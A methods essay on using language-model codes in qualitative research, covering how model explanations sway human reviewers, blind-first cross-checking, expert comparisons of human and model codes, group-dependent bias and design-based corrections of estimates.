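Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive, making human coders 10 percentage points more likely to accept the model's code whether it is right or wrong. If p is the share of the model's codes that are right, accuracy changes by 0.10p − 0.10(1 − p), or 0.10 × (2p − 1). Accuracy rises by 8 points if 90% of the codes are right, stays the same if half are right, and falls by 6.4 points if only 18% are right.

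The last figure is roughly the share of correct codes among those that Ahtisham and colleagues' detector flagged. A persuasive explanation would therefore do the most harm on the codes that a team has selected for checking. Explanations could help reviewers in a pilot study of randomly chosen codes, most of them correct, but do harm when reviewers check only flagged codes.

If the model is very accurate, human review may not improve accuracy. Suppose 90% of the model's codes are right, and reviewers accept 95% of the right codes and 60% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895, slightly below the 0.90 the team would get by accepting every code without review.

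### Mistakes that readers overlook

Readers can miss errors in an explanation even when it is easy to check in principle. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. GPT-4V had written the original explanations, and the researchers planted errors in most of them. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

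| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

In coding, an explanation for Adaptive might skip a step by never mentioning the daughter. Readers were much worse at spotting such gaps than at spotting contradictions or invented details. Software can already catch invented quotations, so human attention would be most valuable for finding omissions. Six AI models given the same task also did worst on omissions, detecting 30% to 68% of them. Park and colleagues note that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. But participants were told to look for errors, and reviewers working through hundreds of codes may notice fewer.

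Participants who missed a planted error agreed with the model's judgement more (4.08 on a seven-point scale) than those who found one (3.30). Finding an error may have lowered agreement, or people who already agreed with the model may have read less critically. In either case, a reviewer's agreement with the model is poor evidence that they examined the explanation.

Wording also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so for 40.5% of explanations with confident phrases such as "it is evident that", 47.0% of those with neutral wording and 50.4% of those with hedges such as "might". Their agreement and trust hardly changed. A team could reasonably tell its model to avoid confident phrases. Hedges are already a weak sign of doubt, and requiring them everywhere would make them useless for that purpose.

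Readers' preferences are a poor guide to which explanation format best helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning on mathematical, factual and logical questions in six formats. The final answers were correct, but the researchers had inserted an error in some of the reasoning. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the inserted errors and reported an error in 7.7% of the error-free texts. With the most popular format, which sets out a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1% of the inserted errors and reported an error in 19.2% of the error-free texts.

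Participants considered the format that splits a problem into smaller questions best for locating errors. With it, they located 90.5% of the errors but also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 20.8%. Each person judged only one text per format in this part of the study, so the differences in false alarms reflect only a few people's judgments. Lim and colleagues also used problems with definite answers, which most coding decisions don't have. Still, a team choosing between formats would learn more by testing its coders on a few planted errors in each than by asking which format they like.

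### Arguments for and against a code

If one-sided explanations persuade people, showing the other side too might help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o had written an argument for and an argument against each answer, and participants saw one or both. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For the answer "bedroom", the argument in favour was that a bedroom is a private space, and the argument against was that people often share one.

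The ratings without arguments come from an earlier study of the same questions. The table gives mean ratings for right and wrong answers:

| Arguments shown | Social situations, right / wrong | General knowledge, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 / 2.34 | 4.35 / 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 / 2.81 | 3.91 / 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 / 1.85 | 3.28 / 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 / 2.39 | 3.70 / 2.24 |

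Arguments against an answer had the largest effect, lowering the plausibility ratings of right answers by more than a point. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can make people doubt it.

For a coding team, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers matters more than either rating alone, because it reflects how well people can tell the two apart. The gap was smaller in every condition with arguments than when people saw none. With both arguments on the screen, it fell from 1.76 to 0.97 for social situations and from 1.94 to 1.46 for general knowledge.

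Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, view two-sided explanations more favourably. About 25 people per group judged whether an AI system's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were right. The researchers chose school leavers who knew the subjects but would struggle to solve the problems themselves, and selected the answers so that half were wrong.

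| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Participants who saw a two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers and still accepted more right ones than participants who saw no explanation. The differences are small, though, and each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of 7 points is about what chance typically produces. The paper's main results don't include significance tests. Participants who saw the full reasoning trace were as accurate overall as those who saw the two-sided explanation.

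Palod and colleagues' main claim, that explanations increase false trust, doesn't match their results. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. The results better support the claim that one-sided arguments led people to accept many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones.

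Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they couldn't be records of how the first model reached its answers. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that readers can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation.

The two experiments' results on two-sided explanations may differ because their participants knew different amounts about the questions. Participants given science problems had little basis for judging the answers themselves, so an objection helped them. Those rating common-sense answers already judged well, and the arguments made them rely less on what they knew. If that is right, opposing arguments should help new coders more than coders who know the codebook, but nobody has tested this on coding.

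The kind of argument probably matters too. GPT-4o argued against "bedroom" by relying on a circumstance that isn't in the question, and one can imagine such circumstances for almost any answer. A coding team can require both arguments to include quotes from the passage. This would rule out a suggestion that the man with the calendar might have asked his daughter to keep it, because the passage contains no such request.

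### Other remedies

Telling people that a suggestion comes from AI seems to make little difference. Schroeder and colleagues told one group, which rated the suggestions about as helpful as other groups did. Majorities in that group still chose more than 80% of the suggestions. How the suggestions were displayed mattered more. When the suggested codes were already highlighted among the answer options, 38% of them were chosen by all five coders, compared with 8% when people worked unaided. A team that has to show suggestions should at least avoid highlighting answer options in advance.

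Schroeder and colleagues propose showing the model's confidence or several alternative codes, but they didn't test either. On the law-school questions, overall accuracy was about the same when probabilities were shown for each option as when only the answer was shown.

Probabilities may be more useful for deciding when to ask a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers to the visual puzzles would have been if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants who saw the probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from the same participants' answers, so the result needs to be tested in a new experiment. The method also depends on probabilities that track errors.

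He and colleagues found that accuracy improved for 6 of 10 participants who revised their prompts after looking at 50 tweets per round, compared with 3 of 10 who looked at 10 tweets. These are small numbers, but showing people more tweets takes little extra effort and gives them more of the material itself to judge by.

People who decide before seeing the model's answer can still be swayed by it. The 27 participants who solved the visual puzzles in stages had all committed to an answer first, and many still changed it. The odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower for each additional point of initial confidence. But the procedure does preserve each person's unaided answer, which a team needs to compare independent human and model codes.

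## Designing a cross-check that keeps human and model independent

A human code checks the model only if the person chose it without knowing the model's choice. In an invented example, a person and a model each code the same 1,000 items as yes or no. The person gets 100 wrong and the model gets 150 wrong. Their errors are independent, so the model is wrong on 15% of the items the person gets wrong, the same rate as on the rest.

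The person and the model are therefore both wrong on 0.15 × 100 = 15 decisions. The person alone is wrong on 85 and the model alone on 135, so both are right on the other 765. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the person and the model agree on 765 + 15 = 780 decisions.

Now suppose the person reads the model's explanation first and adopts its code in 88 (40%) of the 220 cases where they would have differed. The model was right in 34 of these (0.4 × 85), so the person avoids an error. It was wrong in the other 54 (0.4 × 135), so the person adopts the model's error.

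| | Person codes blind | Person reads the explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 765 + 34 = 799 |
| Only the person wrong | 85 | 85 − 34 = 51 |
| Only the model wrong | 135 | 135 − 54 = 81 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 + 54 = 69 |
| Agreement | 765 + 15 = 780 | 799 + 69 = 868 |
| Person's errors | 85 + 15 = 100 | 51 + 69 = 120 |

The person and the model now agree on 88 more decisions, even though the person makes 20 more errors. If yes is the right answer half the time and wrong yeses are as common as wrong noes, kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.74, or from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

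Many teams would now review the disagreements. If the reviewer settles every one correctly, blind coding takes 220 reviews and leaves 15 errors. Reading the model's output first takes 88 fewer reviews, 132 in all, but leaves 69 errors, 54 more than blind coding. Even a careful reviewer will find none of those 69, because they are all in cases where the coder and the model agreed.

Coding blind doesn't guarantee independent errors, since a difficult passage can mislead a person and a model in the same way. If the model shares 60 of the person's 100 errors, the two agree on 870 decisions, and both figures are close to what reading first produced. The team can't use the agreement figure to tell these situations apart, or to tell either from good coding, so it has to check some of the decisions on which the person and the model agree.

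### Coding first and reading afterwards

A procedure that keeps the two sets of codes apart has five steps:

1. The human coders code the whole sample without seeing the model's codes or explanations, and the team locks their file.
2. Only then does the team open the model's codes and explanations.
3. A third person, the adjudicator, reviews every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements.
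4. The adjudicator sees the human's and the model's reasons in the same format and in random order, without knowing which is which.
5. The team logs every change, and keeps the locked codes next to the final ones.

The coders have to finish the whole sample and lock their codes before anyone reads an explanation. A coder who reads the explanations for the first 200 passages will apply the model's interpretation of Adaptive to the next 200, even if the model's output for those is hidden. The codes need to be locked because the anchoring experiments showed that people often change an answer even after committing to it. Agreement figures should come from the locked codes.

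To hide the source of each explanation from the adjudicator, the coder and the model can both use the same short form, with the code, one quotation from the passage, the codebook rule, and one sentence connecting them. Otherwise the adjudicator would soon recognise the model's explanation, which is usually longer and smoother than a coder's note. Coders can save time by writing reasons only for the passages under review, as long as they do so before seeing the model's. With the source hidden, the adjudicator can't favour a reason because a senior colleague wrote it, or accept or dismiss one because software did.

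The adjudicator should also code each passage before reading any reasons. This matters most when the human and the model agree, because both reasons then support the same code and the adjudicator sees no case against it. Mixing agreements and disagreements in one list keeps the adjudicator from knowing which passages are in dispute.

How many agreements to review depends on what the team wants to know. In the example, a sample of 100 from the 780 agreements would contain about two shared errors, and about one time in eight it would contain none. A sample of 100 from the 868 agreements after reading first would contain about eight. Samples of this size are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to correct every shared error. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, or more than 20 errors among the 780.

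The log can also show how often the reasons changed the adjudicator's decision. Suppose the adjudicator's first codes match the model's in 40% of the disagreements, but the final decisions match the model's in 60%. The reasons then changed the outcome in at least a fifth of the disagreements. Someone should reread those passages to see whether the reasons supplied something the adjudicator had missed or merely sounded better.

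### When a model's reason should overturn a human code

The adjudicator should overturn a human code when the model's reason points to words in the passage and a rule in the codebook that the coder overlooked. Suppose a woman spends most of a long answer on what her husband does for her, and mentions in passing that she sets an alarm for her tablets. The coder chose Non-adaptive and quoted the part about the husband. The model chose Adaptive, quoted the alarm, and cited the codebook's example of an alarm for medication. The adjudicator can find the alarm in the passage and the example in the codebook, and can see that the coder's reason mentions neither, so the human code should change.

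The code should change even if the explanation is unfaithful. If the model chose Adaptive only because the interviewer had said "adapted", the alarm would still be in the passage and the rule would still be in the codebook, and these determine which code is right. Checking the text against the rule would also justify recoding the DACA tweet, which both human coders had miscoded under their own rule. A faithful explanation may give no reason to change a code, as when the model correctly reports that the interviewer's wording produced its code.

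Faithfulness matters again when the team wants to rely on the model for passages that nobody reads, because a good reason for one code doesn't show that the next code has one too.

The passage about the man with the calendar needs a different decision, because the codebook doesn't say who has to keep the calendar. The adjudicator should record that the codebook has a gap instead of choosing the code with the better argument. Once the team has filled the gap, it has to apply the new rule to every passage of this kind, including those on which the person and the model agreed.

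The same standard applies to human coders. A coder's reason that cites no words and no rule, such as a feeling that the patient isn't really coping, shouldn't override the model's code just because a person wrote it.

### A blind comparison of human and model codes

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, an outside expert judged human and model codes without knowing their source, so neither counted as correct in advance. Three trained people and five models used a 72-code codebook to code 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. A message could receive several codes. The expert, who had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, then compared 855 pairs of code sets, with both sets in a pair applied to the same message. The expert saw only the codes, without explanations that might have swayed the choice.

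In 555 of the pairs, one set of codes came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the human codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times. The 95% confidence interval for the human share is 47.0% to 55.9%, so there is no sign of a general preference for either.

The agreement figures had suggested the opposite. The study measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. A team that judged only by agreement would have concluded that the models coded much worse.

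The even split also depends on which models took part:

| Model | Comparisons with a preference | Expert preferred the model's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 102 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 102 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 106 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 103 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 102 | 37.3% |

The first three models together won 171 of 310 comparisons (55%), a lead that could still be due to chance. The two weaker ones lost significantly more often than they won. All five now have newer successors, so the study's method is more useful to a team than its ranking.

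The study then combined agreement with the expert's preferences to decide who should apply each code:

| Who should code | Number of codes | Agreement between people and models | Expert's preference where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with little or no review | 6 | High | Model's codes at least about as often |
| Model, with doubtful cases going to a person | 16 | Moderate | Model's codes often enough |
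| Model in preference to a person | 12 | Low | Model's codes more often |
| Person | 15 | Mostly low | Human codes two to five times as often |

Inquiry and Deep Questions is one of the 12 codes on which the models did better. The expert sided with the model 65% of the time when only a model had assigned this code, and with the person 23% of the time when only a person had. For Tiered Scaffolding, one of the 15 codes reserved for people, the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people. Codes like Tiered Scaffolding depend on a teaching purpose that the message implies but does not state.

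For the 16 codes in the middle, the study recommends using the model's stated confidence to decide which codings a person should check, but only after testing this on the codebook being used. Claude Opus's codes matched the human ones 83% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 0.9, and 17% of the time at its lowest levels. GPT-4o never reported more than 0.9, so a threshold at that point would have sent all its codes to a person.

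These categories are much less certain than the overall result. The median code had only 18 contested comparisons. The expert also judged whole sets, so a code could get credit for a win that was due to another code in the same set. Most importantly, there was only one expert, and another might have sided with the human coders, as the study acknowledges. Those coders had written the definitions, so where they applied a code narrowly, they may have intended to. The claim that using models for the 12 codes would improve the coding is therefore too strong. A team could more safely treat such a list as the codes whose definitions it needs to discuss.

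Adding more models doesn't replace an independent human coder. Pairs of models had Jaccard similarities of 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.23 to 0.34 between each model and the human coders, which suggests that the models have similar tendencies in how they code. When all five models assigned the same code, the human coders had also assigned it 63% of the time. Of the codes that the human coders assigned, 32% were not assigned by any model.

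### Separating model errors from ambiguous passages

Some disagreements arise because the task is ambiguous, not because a coder made a mistake. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from this ambiguity. They used four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student has said. Two graduate students who had not helped produce the reference codes coded up to 40 items per task, using the same instructions as the models. The study used these new coders' errors as a measure of each task's ambiguity.

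Let h be the new coders' error rate and m the model's. The part of m that the method attributes to ambiguity is

h / (h + m) × m

and the remainder counts as the model's own. Xu and colleagues calculate this separately for errors of one category and for larger ones, because confusing neighbouring levels usually does less damage to later analysis.

GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Most of the improvement was in errors attributed to the model, while errors attributed to ambiguity changed by less than 1%. Better prompts produced the same pattern. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that a better model or prompt can't remove errors rooted in the task.

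That is plausible, but the formula produces some of the stability. Suppose the new coders are wrong on 10% of the items, and a better model cuts its error rate from 40% to 20%. The part attributed to ambiguity falls from 8% to 6.7% and the model's own part from 32% to 13.3%, whatever the reason for the improvement. The formula also uses only error rates, so it would give the same result if the coders and the model had made their errors on completely different items. The main results use only 20 items per task.

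A coding team can test more directly whether a disputed passage is ambiguous or miscoded by giving the disputed passages, mixed with undisputed ones, to two new coders. If the new coders disagree with each other about a passage, it is probably ambiguous. If both choose the original human code, the model is probably wrong, and if both choose the model's code, the team should look again at the human one. This method also works for yes-or-no codes, which have no neighbouring levels.

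The team shouldn't force a decision on passages that remain ambiguous. It can report the result twice, with all of them coded one way and then the other. If Adaptive covers 45% of the passages on one reading and 52% on the other, readers need to see both figures.

### Why reading explanations can't replace a random sample

Reading a few hundred explanations can't replace having people code a few hundred passages, though it would take much less work. Wrong codes can come with explanations that are true of the passage, and codes that the model missed may have no explanation at all. A team also can't estimate the error rate from explanations chosen for their hesitant wording, because wrong codes with confident explanations would rarely get into the sample.

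Errors that differ between groups of speakers are even harder to see this way. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 applied 19 of the same codes. The prompt for each code contained a definition, four worked examples and an instruction to write an interpretation of the passage before labelling it.

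For many codes, the researchers found that the models' errors, measured against the sociologists' codes, were related to characteristics of the interviewee such as refugee status, sex and education. The errors of simple classifiers that the team trained on the sociologists' codes showed such a relationship for only one of 19 codes.

These errors changed the findings. According to the sociologists' codes, low educational ambitions were significantly more common in interviews with refugees than with hosts. With GPT-3.5's codes, the difference reversed and was no longer significant. GPT-3.5's codes also made parents seem significantly more likely to have low ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' codes did not support. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as frequent as religious ones in the human coding and about 3 times as frequent in GPT-3.5's.

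The models are old, worked from machine translations and coded them poorly, with an average F1 of 0.41 for GPT-3.5. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but Törnberg found in 2026 that identity cues still shifted the codes that 19 models assigned. The test would also attribute the sociologists' own errors to the model if those errors varied with refugee status.

Ashwin and colleagues considered it "probably preferable" to train a small classifier on the human codes instead of using a language model, but softened this to "may be preferable" in the 2025 journal version. A team that has human codes for a random sample can also keep the model's codes and correct the result.

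### Correcting an estimate with the sample

The correction is called design-based supervised learning. It needs a sample in which every passage had a known chance of selection. Each passage then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human code − prediction)

The prediction can be the model's code, with 1 for Adaptive and 0 for Non-adaptive. R is 1 if the passage is in the human-coded sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the passage's probability of being selected. For a passage outside the sample, the second term is zero, so the corrected value is the prediction. For a passage in the sample, the error is multiplied by 1/π because it also represents similar errors that nobody checked. R/π averages 1 over many possible samples, so the prediction cancels out and the corrected value equals the human code on average.

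In the earlier invented example of 1,000 passages from women, the model wrongly coded 90 of the 500 Adaptive passages as Non-adaptive, leaving 410. Suppose people code a random 200 of the 1,000, so π is 0.2, and find 18 of the 90 errors. Each of those 18 passages gets the value 0 + (1 / 0.2) × (1 − 0) = 5. Every other passage keeps the model's code. The corrected total is 410 + 18 × 5 = 500, or 50%, which removes the false difference between women and men.

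A value of 5 makes no sense as a code for one passage, so the corrected values are useful only for averages and other statistics. The sample would also rarely contain exactly 18 of the errors. With 200 human codes, the 95% margin for these 1,000 passages is about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the team used only the 200 human codes, the margin would be about 6.2 points. The model's codes are therefore worth using despite their bias.

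A team usually calculates the prediction with a statistical model that combines the language model's code with characteristics such as the speaker's gender. The team fits this model on part of the sample and predicts the rest, so that it never uses a passage to predict itself. Poor predictions widen the margin of error but don't bias the estimate. The team can also use the corrected values in place of the codes in a regression, which would have been one way to fix the comparison between refugees and hosts.

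A team can't check only suspicious explanations, because the formula divides by π, and a passage with no chance of selection has a π of 0. But the chances don't have to be equal. The team can check every code whose explanation contradicts the codebook (π = 1) and one in ten of the others (π = 0.1), counting each error found among the others ten times. Explanations then help direct the checking without distorting the estimate. Repeated runs can also direct the checking. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* uses the votes from ten runs to identify unstable codes for human review, and a team could give those codes a higher π.

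Fang and colleagues advise planning the sample so that each group the study will compare has enough human codes. They also recommend balancing the sample across the codes. Balancing works with the correction if the team does it by the model's codes and records each item's resulting probability of selection. Without those records, a balanced sample would give the wrong overall rate.

### When the human codes contain errors too

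The formula treats the human codes as correct, which the shared errors in the opening example were not. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, therefore apply the correction twice. Some of the human-coded passages also go to an adjudicator, each with a known probability ρ. The adjudicator's decisions correct the human codes:

corrected human value = prediction + (V / ρ) × (adjudicator's code − prediction)

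V is 1 if the adjudicator reviewed the passage and 0 otherwise. The prediction now uses the human codes as well as the model's. The corrected human values then replace the human code in the earlier formula.

This suits the blind-first procedure. The adjudicator sees every disagreement, so ρ is 1 for disagreements. If the adjudicator also reviews one agreement in ten, ρ is 0.1 for agreements, and each shared error found among them counts ten times. If the adjudicator reviewed no agreements, ρ would be 0 for them and the shared errors would remain in the estimate.

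Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated datasets of 50,000 items, in which difficult items tended to mislead both human coders. They first treated the majority view of two coders as correct. The resulting 95% confidence intervals for a regression coefficient never contained the true value, because a vote doesn't remove errors that the coders share. With the double correction, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. On real Wikipedia comments coded for personal attacks, the method's typical error was about 15% smaller than that of an estimate that used the adjudicated codes and discarded the other human codes. When the simulated coders were very unreliable, their codes added almost nothing.

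Chew and Williams suggest having people code 10% to 20% of the items and sending 10% to 25% of those to an adjudicator, mostly items with disagreements. Precision depends mainly on the number of human codes, so a project with 2,000 passages would need higher percentages than one with 50,000.

The corrected estimate still describes what the adjudicator would decide. If the adjudicator misreads Adaptive, or has come to share the model's reading by studying its explanations, the estimate will have the same bias. A second adjudicator who codes some of the same passages can reveal this problem, provided the two haven't discussed them.

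### What to publish

Readers of a study that reports 87% agreement can't tell from that figure whether the coders worked blind. The published record should contain:

- the complete prompt, with the codebook as the model received it and the order of code and explanation
- the model's exact version, its settings and the dates of the runs
- all the explanations, with a note of whether each saved text is an explanation, a reasoning trace or a summary of one
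- who saw which codes and explanations, and when, including anything the coders saw while they were training or revising the codebook
- the locked human codes, the model's codes, the adjudicator's codes and the log of changes
- how the team selected passages for human coding and review, with the probabilities
- the level of agreement that the team set as its target before coding, and the level it reached
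- the results of every test of the explanations, including tests that found nothing.

A few selected explanations in an appendix are a poor substitute for the full set, because almost any model will produce some that read well. With the full set, another researcher can search for contradictions, compare the reasons given for men and women, or rerun the prompt on a newer model.

Publishing everything may conflict with confidentiality, since explanations quote the interviews and can identify people even after the team has removed names from the transcripts. If it does, the team can deposit the explanations in an archive that vets researchers before giving them access, and publish the codes, the probabilities and a log without quotations.
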